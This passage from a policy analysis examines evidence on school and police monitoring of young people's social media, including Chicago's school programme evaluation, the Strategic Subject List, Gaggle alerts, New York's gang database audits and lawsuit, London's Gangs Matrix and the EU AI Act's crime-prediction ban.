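The researchers counted shootings anywhere in the city, not just at school. They found no real difference in the first year, when most schools did not start until the second semester because funding was delayed and analysts needed time to learn the software.

A p-value of 0.13 means that if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13 percent of the time. Researchers usually look for a figure below 5 percent. The p-value implies that the second-year result is compatible with anything from about 5.5 fewer victims per 1,000 students to 0.7 more. If the true effect is the measured 2.4 fewer victims per 1,000, the programme would spare 24 students in every 10,000, which would be a remarkable success. A new trial would need about three and a half times as many schools to have an 80 percent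 chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The third-year figures appear to be running totals, because separate annual rates that high would probably imply many more than the 230 or so victims the researchers counted over the three years. If so, the third-year gap includes much of the second-year gap and does not independently confirm it.

The fall in suspensions is statistically stronger but is weaker evidence about violence. School staff decide whom to suspend, and one aim of the programme was to replace suspensions with conversations. A school could therefore suspend far fewer students without any change in how they behaved. The evaluation also tested eight outcomes in each of three years. Two of the 24 results had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

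Arrests, including those for violence, hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring given the concern that the police unit's involvement would lead to many more arrests, but analysts referred so few students that even a large rise in arrests among them would barely affect a school's average. Since arrests for violence did not fall, they also provide no evidence that students were committing less violence, though many shooters may have gone unidentified or attended other schools.

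### Other explanations for the gap

Only some of the Chicago schools were chosen at random, so the two groups being compared may have differed from the start. Of the eight high schools that began the programme in the first year, the district chose five and three were chosen at random. One of those three, Amandla Charter, withdrew after a year. The third-year results depend entirely on schools from the first-year cohort.

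The district selected its schools partly for their high numbers of suspensions, arrests and serious misconduct. Schools chosen during a bad spell often improve without help because bad spells end. The comparison schools were also high-need, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The University of Chicago Crime Lab acknowledged that including schools the district chose made the design less reliable than a true randomised trial, but kept them because leaving them out would have made the sample much smaller.

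Before the programme began, students at programme schools already averaged 0.57 misconduct incidents a year, 38 percent fewer than the 0.92 at comparison schools. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few schools even a large difference may not be. Misconduct at programme schools was 48 percent lower in the first year, when most had the programme for only half the year, and the gap then narrowed. One would expect this pattern if much of the difference existed beforehand. The researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and earlier records, but this helps only with differences those records capture.

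The referrals also seem too few to explain such a large effect. Analysts referred about 13 of every 1,000 students at programme schools because of their posts. For those referrals alone to explain 2.4 fewer victims per 1,000, roughly one in six of the referred students would have had to escape a shooting because of the programme. The first schools to join may have had more referrals than average, which would lower that share. The researchers also expected each intervention to protect other people by preventing retaliation. Unless it protected many others in this way, chance or differences between the schools are more likely explanations.

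Even if the programme worked, the study can't show which part of it was responsible. A student whose post worried an analyst might get a mentor, regular check-ins and a plan for staying out of trouble. Any of these might also help a student whom a teacher, rather than an analyst, had noticed. The comparison schools also had some monitoring, since most staff the researchers interviewed said their schools already looked at students' pages informally. The evaluation therefore compared organised searches and extra support with informal searches and the usual support. To learn what the organised searches add, a district would have to offer the same support in every school and assign analysts to only half of them.

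The result provides even less evidence about automated alerts. The district's safety chief, Jadine Chou, said the software missed many worrying cases, so whatever the programme achieved probably depended on the analysts.

Other researchers could test some of these explanations with the data from Kapustin's (2022) *Chicago Public Schools "Connect and Redirect to Respect" (CRR) Program, Illinois, 2015-2018*, which are available to those who sign a restricted-use agreement and obtain ethics approval. They could start by repeating the analysis using only the randomly assigned schools. Results for America's *Connect & Redirect to Respect Program* (2025), an entry in a catalogue for local governments, still calls the programme promising based on this single study, though it mentions that the shooting result was not significant.

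### Whom the analysts referred

The students referred because of their posts were mostly Black boys who had already been in trouble.

| | No intervention | Referred by traditional means | Referred through social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 43,366 | 788 | 349 |
| Black | 47.1% | 77.8% | 85.4% |
| Hispanic | 38.7% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Male | 50.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% |
| Arrested before | 5.3% | 27.0% | 42.4% |
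| Earlier out-of-school suspensions per student | 0.33 | 1.69 | 2.44 |
| Grade point average | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

These figures imply that the social media searches picked out Black students at about six times the rate of other students, compared with about four times for the traditional referrals they were meant to supplement, which came mostly from school staff. The searches also produced a much larger gap between boys and girls than the referrals did.

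That doesn't prove the analysts chose the wrong students. Young people with several suspensions and an arrest may well be in more danger than their classmates, and Black boys in Chicago may have faced a greater risk of being shot. But suspensions and arrests also reflect how closely adults were already watching them. The evaluation doesn't report how many of the 349 were later shot or how many shooting victims the analysts had never flagged. Without those figures, broken down by race, readers can't tell from it whether the disparity matched the difference in risk.

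The grant comes to about $6,300 per social media referral. This overstates the cost of finding a student, since the grant also paid for the evaluation and for work in elementary schools.

### The successor programme

Chicago's school district began a new programme, Supporting Our Students, in 2022. It had won a $750,000 federal grant for the programme two years earlier and planned to spend $450,000 of that on monitoring over three years. The district hired Safer Schools Together to do the monitoring and gave the police a smaller role.

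The contract set the district targets of 10 percent fewer serious infractions, suspensions and expulsions, and 5 percent fewer student arrests. None of these targets measures how many students are shot or hurt, and the district can lower the number of suspensions by changing its rules. The district also had no comparison schools, so it could not know whether the programme had caused any improvement.

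The firm had to report every two weeks how many worrying behaviours it had flagged, how many students were involved and how many received help. When Chalkbeat requested these reports, the district refused, saying they contained highly sensitive information about students. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of individual cases, but a much less convincing one for withholding totals. Chou said there had been "a small number of successes" but gave no details, and suggested that the district might publish combined figures later. No results or independent evaluation have become public since, and it is unclear whether the district renewed the 13-month contract.

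The firm's own evidence was mostly about how much work it had done. In its proposal, the firm said it had supplied reports to 80 districts in two years and consulted on 1,600 interventions, and it quoted a satisfied safety official in California. An intervention can save a life, embarrass a teenager over a song lyric or do nothing, and counting interventions does not distinguish between these outcomes.

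### When police had a list but no plan

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, an earlier experiment, shows what can happen when police identify people at risk without offering them much help. Its first version identified people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. The list did not use social media posts. In March 2013 Chicago's police put 426 people on it. More than three quarters were Black, and their average age at their latest arrest was under 23.

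In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, followed the 426 people on the list for a year. They compared this group with unlisted people who had similar arrest records and links to homicide victims, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list.

People on Chicago's list and a matched group did not differ significantly in their chance of being shot or killed. The city's homicides fell after the list came out, but the decline had begun months earlier. Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure rests on nine arrests among those listed and five in the matched group. Listed people were also 39 percent more likely to have some recorded contact with the police.

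The extra contact didn't explain the extra arrests. The researchers thought detectives had more likely used the list to find suspects after a shooting, an explanation that the police department itself offered. Solving more shootings would be a benefit, but the department had promised prevention, and the list was meant to protect young people whom the formula had selected because they were in danger of becoming victims.

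Police commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names on the list. At more than two thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned it. Most districts just told officers to contact the people listed. Only one of the 22 districts had a commander or representative who visited listed people or their families with someone who could arrange services.

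The two studies are too imprecise to show that Chicago's schools succeeded where its police failed because the schools offered support. The RAND estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of more than 60 percent in the odds of being a shooting victim to a rise of about 75 percent. Its best estimate was a fall of about 20 percent, not very different from the schools' 30 percent. Neither study found a reliable effect on who was shot or ruled out a large one.

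The police replied that their software's predictions had improved since the pilot, according to the BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*. The software's developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure is right, the model had improved greatly, but better predictions save lives only if someone uses them to intervene effectively.

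The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the model. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model covered anyone arrested in the previous four years. It could therefore score people arrested for minor, non-violent offences but not gunshot victims who had never been arrested.

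The department did not update these scores from August 2016 until January 2019. Officers also misunderstood them. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified only 16 percent as confirmed members. The department ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

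### What schools know about account monitoring

In July 2025, O'Daffer and colleagues cited a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used technology to monitor students online. They also noted that there was little research on whether the products work. No independent study had shown that such monitoring measurably reduced violence or suicide, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, a summary of the 2025 investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. A 2023 RAND report had found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

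The effect of monitoring is hard to study because the outcomes it is meant to prevent are rare. A district of 100,000 students might lose an average of ten a year to suicide. Chance alone would often push the annual number as low as seven or as high as 13, so if monitoring prevented two deaths a year, the district would struggle to notice. The lack of proof that monitoring saves lives is therefore poor evidence that it never does. Researchers could find out more by pooling records from many districts and comparing those that had already bought the software with those that bought it later.

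Until someone does this, the best figures come from districts that keep track of their alerts. Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 from Gaggle in ten months. Officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, leaving about 400 that they thought deserved some attention. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. At a July 2024 meeting reported by Lurye, school board member Anne Costello defended the software, saying "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good".

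Many parents would accept 800 false alarms to save even one of those students, but the district knew only how many threats it had detected, not whether the alerts had prevented any deaths. A friend or teacher might have noticed some of the same students, and the figures do not include students in danger who never triggered an alert. An alert also helps only if someone can respond to it. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told the reporters that sending more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

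*Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the Lawrence district adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alarms, then quietly switched to a similar service called ManagedMethods. The best available figures therefore describe a system that is no longer in use, as with Chicago's police list.

### The costs schools can already see

False alarms take up staff time. If each of Lawrence's roughly 800 non-issues took someone 15 minutes to check, the total would be 200 hours, or five working weeks, over the ten months. Cases where staff call in a student or phone a parent would take longer. This may be manageable for a large district, but the hours probably come from counsellors and administrators who are supposed to help students in real trouble.

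Secrecy has also cost the Lawrence school district money. Student journalists asked for contracts and internal messages about its change of software, and the district took months to respond. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and in 2026 ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A district that handled such requests more openly could use the same software without this expense.

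The Vancouver, Washington, leak shows that the privacy risk of monitoring grows with the amount of material a company stores. Reporters could open almost 3,500 student documents without a password, including accounts of suicide attempts. At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender identity, and the monitoring had potentially revealed this to school officials even before the leak. Gaggle says the links must still work without a login for the first 72 hours because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. This access also weakens protection for everyone whose writing set off an alert.

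Schools can also reveal a student's secrets while trying to help. When Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted the monitoring software Gaggle, an advocate for LGBTQ+ people said a self-harm alert had led one family to learn of their child's sexuality or gender identity. Another student told the school board about losing trust in teachers. The board voted to stop using the software because it did not think the benefits were worth the risk to students' relationships with adults.

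There is more evidence that students dislike monitoring than that it changes what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, six in ten students said they would feel uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online if they knew someone was monitoring them. This suggests that monitored students may hold back, but the survey did not compare what students wrote with and without monitoring.

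Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, surveyed 529 people in October 2019. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), support for schools monitoring social media averaged 3.8 among people aged 18 to 22 and 4.9 among parents and teachers. The young adults' average was close to neutral, but their views were polarised, and some feared that monitoring would damage trust between students and schools. Respondents from racial and ethnic minorities saw greater risks than white respondents did. Most of the young adults were probably imagining the effects of monitoring rather than describing their own experience of it.

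Burke and colleagues noted that students in several studies of school security cameras thought the cameras simply moved risky behaviour to places with less surveillance. If online monitoring had the same effect, a school could mistake a fall in alerts for an improvement in students' mental health.

In Chicago's evaluation, attendance rose slightly at programme schools, which is a little evidence against a severe loss of trust. But critics complained that students and their families had not known about the programme, and students can't lose trust over monitoring they don't know about. A district that tells families about monitoring, as Chicago did to some extent in 2022, runs a greater risk of losing students' trust.

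Chou agrees with her critics about the value of that trust. Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools told Chalkbeat that good relationships with adults are what prevent violence, and that spying on children undermines them. Chou said that strong relationships with students and families are "where we get our best information". If monitoring makes students less willing to report a friend's threat, a school could lose warnings that are better than the software's alerts. The Chicago study did not count how often students came forward, so it could not detect such a loss.

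## Can rules, audits and courts limit the harm?

Schools that want to keep both their monitoring software and their pupils' trust need rules that outsiders can check, and so do police departments with gang databases. Auditors, regulators and judges in the United States and Europe have tried several kinds of control, with some success. Outside pressure helped remove thousands of people from gang lists in New York and London. But the changes took years, and New York's police were more willing to adopt new policies than to follow them.

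### What the New York audits changed

New York's Department of Investigation has an inspector general for the police, who can examine police files and publish the findings but cannot order the police to change anything. The inspector general's first report on the gang database, in April 2023, made 17 recommendations. The police accepted 11, rejected five and put one under consideration. By October 2025 they had fully carried out six of the 11, partly carried out four and made no progress on the last, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (2025).

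These totals make the police look more compliant than they were. The inspector general marked the recommendation on entry criteria as implemented because the department had issued written guidance, even though some officers misapplied it. A few officers had named themselves as one of the two independent sources needed to list someone. Other sources said only, in stock phrases, that the precinct knew the person as a member of a particular gang.

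The recommendation that police notify the parents of listed children was rated "partially implemented" because police had adopted a policy with a 60-day deadline, even though they had not notified anyone.

The audits had their greatest effect on deadlines. Police must review each entry after two years if the person was under 18 when last added or renewed, and after three years otherwise. In 2023 the inspector general found that reviews were 69 days late on average, and 189 days late for minors. The follow-up found at least 151 reviews that were six months to more than five years late.

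When the inspector general raised this in April 2025, the police soon replied that they had cut the longest delay to 11 days. In August they said it was eight days. The department found the backlog only when the inspector general's staff asked for more files. It cleared the backlog in September, removing 3,478 names.

That clean-up was equivalent to nearly two thirds of the list's decline between June 2024 and October 2025, when it reached 8,563 active names. Most of the decline therefore came from police applying deadlines they already had, after outsiders kept asking for documents. The department had given assurances that did not account for the largest backlog.

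In January 2026 the NYPD accepted all 13 of the inspector general's new recommendations. The detective who nominates a child for the database will have to notify the parents, and the department will check that this happens. A supervisor must approve every renewal, and police must look for overdue reviews every three months.

Only another audit can show whether officers follow these rules. The New York City Department of Investigation found that the police had fully implemented 120 of the 238 recommendations, on all subjects, made between 2015 and the end of 2024, or about half. In April 2026 the department put the figure at more than 75 percent, but this included recommendations that police had partly implemented or accepted only in principle. The higher figure could therefore include a promise to notify parents even if police had not contacted any.

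### The gang database in court

Unlike an auditor, a court can order the police to stop. The three Black men who sued New York in April 2025 want a federal judge to shut the database down. On 29 December 2025, Judge Brian Cogan refused to dismiss their case. Their lawyers announced the decision in *Plaintiffs Defeat City's Motion to Dismiss in Litigation* (Legal Aid Society, January 2026).

The main dispute was over standing, meaning whether the men had enough at stake to ask for an order changing police practice. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court had ruled that a man whom police had put in a dangerous chokehold lacked standing to seek such an order, because one past chokehold did not show that police would choke him again. New York's lawyers argued that the same reasoning applied to the men on the gang list.

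Cogan disagreed, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Two of the men described repeated stops for petty violations, followed by long detentions and questions about other matters. Cogan found it plausible that this treatment would continue as long as the database existed and they were in it. He doubted that the third man, whom police had stopped only twice, had standing to seek such an order, but one plaintiff with standing was enough.

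The ruling also dealt with a problem that affects most secret monitoring. The city argued that people could not seek a court order unless they knew they were on the list, but Cogan answered that being listed could harm people even if they never learned the cause. The city also said the claim assumed that nobody in the database was a gang member, and Cogan replied that police can violate criminals' rights too.

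State law normally requires people to formally notify the city before suing it, and the men had not done this. Cogan let their state claims continue because the men were trying to protect a large group's rights and mainly wanted a court order rather than money.

To win their claim of unconstitutional racial discrimination, the men will need evidence that police discriminated intentionally. The fact that 99 percent of those listed in the database are Black or Hispanic will not be enough by itself. The men also cite a police training presentation that, they allege, described attending the Puerto Rican Day Parade and having "Mexican" tattoos as possible signs of gang membership. The lawsuit may uncover similar documents that an auditor might not think to request.

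The men also lost their privacy by suing. Cogan would not let them remain anonymous, partly because the city needed to investigate their accounts. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 20 January 2026, gives three plaintiffs' real names and so publicly connects them with a gang label they say is false. Cogan also postponed deciding whether they could represent everyone on the list. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, the city answered the complaint in February and the judge set a new schedule in July.

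### The pupils' suit in Lawrence

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. They argued that Gaggle searched them without reason to suspect them when it scanned everything on their school accounts. They also said it had seized students' artwork and interfered with their journalism.

The Supreme Court has given schools more freedom to search than police have. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), it required schools to have only reasonable grounds for suspecting a pupil, and in 1995 it let a school district test athletes for drugs without suspecting any particular student. A district can argue that scanning accounts it owns is a similar safety measure. Students have a good reply, because athletes choose to play and a drug test checks for one thing at a known time, while the software scans almost everything a pupil writes, day and night.

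Student journalists won legal fees in 2026 over the district's handling of records requests, but the award did not settle this question. The district's change of supplier does not settle it either, because the new service does much the same job.

Even if the students win, the ruling might not protect young people from scans of their public posts. American courts have generally found little expectation of privacy in posts that anyone can read. The New York plaintiffs avoid this problem because they use the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures to challenge long detentions rather than the reading of posts. They separately challenge the effect on speech under the First Amendment.

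### The abolition bill and the mayor

New York's City Council could close the database without proving that it is unconstitutional. *Proposed legislation to abolish the Criminal Group Database* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025) describes Intro 798, a bill that would have required the city to notify everyone listed and explain how to request their records before police destroyed them. It did not pass. In January 2026, Councilmember Althea Stevens introduced Int. 460, which would abolish the database and forbid a successor.

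According to Intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 460* (2026), 26 of the council's 51 members sponsor the bill, as does the Public Advocate, who has no vote. The sponsors form a bare majority, but overriding a mayor's veto would take 34 votes. The bill was still in committee in early December 2026.

As a mayoral candidate in September 2025, Zohran Mamdani said he supported the proposal to abolish the NYPD gang database because it was a "vast dragnet" that treated ordinary parts of young people's lives, such as going out late or posting photographs, as suspicious. In January 2026, when he was mayor, Newsday reported that he was standing behind Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch while she praised the database. On 6 April he said that police had made a number of reforms and that the results were part of an "active discussion", according to Amsterdam News' *Calls grow for Mamdani to abolish the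 NYPD gang database* (2026). The next day S.T.O.P. (2026) accused him of backtracking.

The NYCLU, the city's main civil liberties group, said Mamdani and Tisch disagreed over his pledge to delete the database, but he has kept her as commissioner. In November he acted on a different promise, announcing that he would disband the Strategic Response Group, a police unit known for aggressive tactics at protests (Sanders, 2026, *Mamdani unveils plan to disband controversial NYPD unit*). Tisch welcomed that change. A civilian team will take over the unit's protest work, but probably not before 2028.

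Mamdani's allies had disagreed about which police reforms mattered most. Kim (2026) reported in *The divide among Mamdani allies over reforming the NYPD* that democratic socialists were pressing him to disband the protest unit, while the Legal Aid Society and other groups wanted him to focus on policing that falls mainly on Black and Latino New Yorkers. Eli Miller, a law student whose newsletter set off much of the argument, pointed out that a protester chooses to protest, but a Black teenager in the Bronx does not choose to be Black.

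### London's Gangs Matrix

Unlike New York's inspector general, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can issue legally binding orders to police forces. In November 2018 it issued one to London's Metropolitan Police over the Gangs Matrix, a list the force had kept since 2012.

The Matrix graded people red, amber or green by their risk of committing violence. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that the Matrix listed 3,806 people in October 2017, 78 percent of whom were Black. Amnesty also found that police treated some social media activity, such as sharing music videos with gang names or signs, as evidence of gang links.

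The regulator accepted that fighting gang violence was a legitimate purpose but found serious breaches of data protection law. The Matrix did not clearly separate victims of crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the official one, so those people could still be monitored. Police also shared the information too widely with other public bodies. The regulator gave the force six months to delete the informal lists, control how it shared data and assess the privacy risks.

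A leak in the London borough of Newham shows the risk of sharing the list. In January 2017 a council employee emailed an unredacted version, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later obtained pictures of it through Snapchat. Some people on the leaked list became victims of violence that year. The regulator fined the council £145,000 in 2019 but could not say whether the leak had caused the violence.

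The order improved the Matrix but did not shut it down. In November 2022, the police accepted that they had operated it unlawfully and had breached people's right to a private life. This settled a case brought by the rapper Awate Suleiman and a campaign group with help from the civil liberties organisation Liberty. The police agreed to remove most of the people with the lowest risk grade, more than 1,000 in total. They closed the Matrix in February 2024.

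The force replaced the Matrix with a Violence Harm Assessment, which it says identifies the people most likely to cause violent harm rather than gang members. If police follow that policy, a friendship or a rap video should count for less. But any ranking based on police records can still exaggerate the danger from people whom officers already watch closely. London's replacement of the Matrix shows why New York's bill would forbid a successor as well as abolish the current database.

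### The European ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling here means automatically judging someone's character or behaviour from their personal data. National authorities enforce the ban and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether the authorities can fine its police, and by how much.

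The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A program that gave a teenager a crime score based only on posts and friendships would probably be illegal. But officers may still use software to help assess whether someone took part in a crime if they already have objective, verifiable facts linking the person to it. A police force might also argue that the ban doesn't cover a score that an officer has reviewed, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the software.

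The ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. It probably does not cover classifiers that mark a message as a threat without predicting what its writer will do, and most of the tools sold to schools work this way. The Act also bans most software that infers pupils' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, but not software that infers them from text, such as a program that looks for anger in a pupil's essay.

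The Act sets stricter duties for uses it calls high-risk, including police tools that use more than profiling to assess how likely a person is to offend. Suppliers will have to check their data for bias, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, the Act will offer less protection in schools, because the high-risk list covers software that monitors exams for cheating but does not mention scanning pupils' accounts for threats.

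### American disclosure and privacy laws

New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish their surveillance policies. The public can comment and the inspector general checks whether police comply, but the law does not let the city council block the purchase of a surveillance tool. Oakland, San Francisco and several other cities require elected officials to approve such tools. Boston's 2021 ordinance also restricts the information about pupils that schools can give to police.

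The New York law has produced useful information, including that police had a product for running fake accounts. After the council strengthened the law, the NYPD revised its gang database policy in February 2026 and expanded the section on outside bodies, according to its *Criminal Group Database* (2026). The inspector general had criticised the previous version for not naming the agencies that could receive information.

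Internal records are better evidence of what police did than a published policy, which describes what they may do, but the records are much harder to get. According to *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* (Pinto, 2026), New York City was still fighting over the release of 125,000 police surveillance records in October 2026, after years of denials, appeals and litigation, and Police Commissioner Tisch risked being held in contempt of court.

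For schools, the main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974. It lets parents see their child's education records and ask for corrections, and it usually requires consent before a school shares them. But a school can share records without consent with a monitoring company it treats as a school official, or with the police in a health or safety emergency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under this law. They can complain to the US Department of Education, but its main penalty, withdrawing federal funds, is too drastic for most individual breaches.

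Another federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to have a policy for monitoring what minors do online. Some districts say the law obliges them to buy monitoring software, but it explicitly does not require anyone to track an identifiable user, so a teacher watching a computer room could be enough.

A California law regulates schools that collect pupils' social media posts. A district must tell pupils and parents about a proposed programme and discuss it at a public meeting. The district may keep only information that bears directly on safety, and pupils can see, correct or delete what the district holds about them. It must destroy the information within a year of the pupil leaving or turning 18. However, the law exempts accounts used exclusively for education, so it does little to limit the scanning of school accounts by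 companies such as Gaggle.

### Platform rules since Geofeedia

In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union in California revealed that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given special access to Geofeedia, whose software Boston's police used. Geofeedia had advertised its product to police as a way to follow protests. The platforms cut off its access, and Geofeedia laid off about half its staff within weeks. In March 2017 Facebook and Instagram explicitly barred developers from using their data to build surveillance tools. Twitter already had a similar rule.

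This control can be fast and severe, but only against companies that depend on a platform's cooperation. It also depends on how the platform defines surveillance. Dataminr, for example, kept its access to Twitter because neither company considered Dataminr's alerts to be surveillance.

Other suppliers copy public pages without permission. Meta sued one of them, Voyager Labs, but the New York police still listed the firm as a supplier three years later. In January 2024, a federal judge weakened Meta's position by ruling, in a separate case against Bright Data, that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out.

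Platforms have little power over the police. Facebook wrote to Los Angeles police in 2021 telling them to stop using fake accounts, which its rules forbid. It can delete such accounts but cannot discipline an officer, and a teenager who accepted a friend request from a fake account has no right to enforce Facebook's rules. A proposed New York law, the STOP FAKES Act, would ban police from using fake accounts to collect information. Zohran Mamdani, then a state assembly member, supported it in 2023.

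### What a buyer or auditor should demand

The record of these controls suggests six demands that a school board, city council or auditor could make before anyone starts scanning.

| Demand | What it should include | How far programmes have met it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | The harm to prevent, and the uses that are forbidden | Common on paper, often too broad |
| False-alarm rates by dialect and group | Results from local messages, checked by people who know the language | Not published in New York, Chicago or Lawrence |
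| A log of police access | Who looked, when, why and what happened next | No public log in New York, Chicago or Lawrence |
| Notice and appeal | A letter to the person or parents, and an independent decision | California requires notice and allows appeals; New York promised notice to parents but sent none |
| Deletion dates | Automatic deletion unless someone justifies renewal | New York had review dates but missed thousands |
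| A condition for shutting down | A result that ends the programme, set in advance | No known example |

None of these programmes has met all six. The requirement for a stated purpose is the easiest to meet, but also the easiest to interpret broadly. The phrase "public safety concerns" in New York's policy on social network tools would allow almost any use. An auditor could check compliance with a more specific purpose, such as "warn an outreach worker about a threat to shoot someone".

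Measuring false-alarm rates takes more work because the buyer needs harmless messages from each group as well as threats. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of one group's harmless messages and 2 percent of another's, an auditor would need about 2,300 harmless messages from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would need more if a few pupils wrote most of them. Lawrence usefully tracked how many alerts were non-issues, but that total cannot show whether the software wrongly flagged one group's writing more often.

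New York's audits left a question about officers' searches unanswered, and the annual figures the police department has agreed to publish will not cover those searches. A log of police access would supply the missing information. If it also recorded how each stop ended, an auditor could see whether people with the label spent longer in custody than others for the same minor offence.

California comes closest on notice and appeal. Police there must generally notify people before adding them to a shared gang database, and people can go to court if police don't remove a label on request. But appeals correct only the errors that people notice and have the energy to fight. In 2016 the state auditor found 42 people in the database who, according to their recorded birth dates, were less than a year old when police added them. Of these, 28 were listed for admitting they were gang members. A routine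 check of birth dates would have caught these mistakes without an appeal.

Entries should be deleted automatically if nobody reviews them. In New York, entries stay active when police miss a review. If they expired on their review dates instead, officers would have to find time to justify keeping a person on the list, and a coding error would be less likely to leave someone labelled for years.

A programme most needs a condition for shutting down when there is little evidence that it works. Chicago's schools set targets for suspensions and arrests, but did not say they would stop monitoring if they missed those targets. Durham's school board ended its pilot and Portland abolished its gang list, but only after the harm had become clear. A school could agree at the start to cancel its contract if, after a year, staff could not identify any pupil they had helped because of an alert and would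 otherwise have missed.

### Does reform protect the practice?

Abolitionists worry that rules like these would make the monitoring look respectable. Obi Afriyie, an organiser at the Legal Defense Fund, told Amsterdam News that reforming a database in which 99 percent of people are Black or Hispanic was "nonsensical". Afriyie argued that removing one harmful feature would not change whom police target. The Legal Aid Society's *Statement in Response to NYC Department of Investigations OIG-NYPD's Report* (2025) made a similar point after two years of policy changes had failed to narrow the racial disparity.

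Mamdani's change of position supports this argument. When a reporter asked in April 2026 about his pledge to close the database, he mentioned the police department's reforms. By then the department had adopted many of the auditors' recommendations, which gave him a reason to reconsider. S.T.O.P. warned that "token reform measures" could suppress efforts to abolish the database.

Afriyie also raised a practical problem that better paperwork would not solve. The city wants credible messengers to calm disputes, and some of them used to be in gangs, so police may have labelled the same people whom the city is asking residents to trust.

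Reformers can answer that reform has already removed thousands of people from the database, while the abolition bill has not yet removed anyone. Michael Gerber, the police department's top lawyer, told the council in February 2025 that police had added 682 people since 2023 and removed 3,192, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent changes and improvements to the criminal group database policies* (2025). The clean-up that September removed thousands more. Officers who search for those people should no longer see an active gang label.

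The audits have also strengthened the abolitionists' case by giving campaigners much information they would otherwise have lacked. The lawsuit draws on the 2023 report, which found that officers had routinely listed people without supporting information. *GANGS Coalition Responds to NYPD-IG Gang Policing Report* (2025) uses the second audit to renew the coalition's call for abolition.

Both sides could test their claims if the council set the database to expire unless police showed that it prevented shootings. Police would need better evidence than they have offered so far. At a 2024 council hearing, officials called the database essential to preventing gun violence but could not say exactly how many shootings it had prevented.
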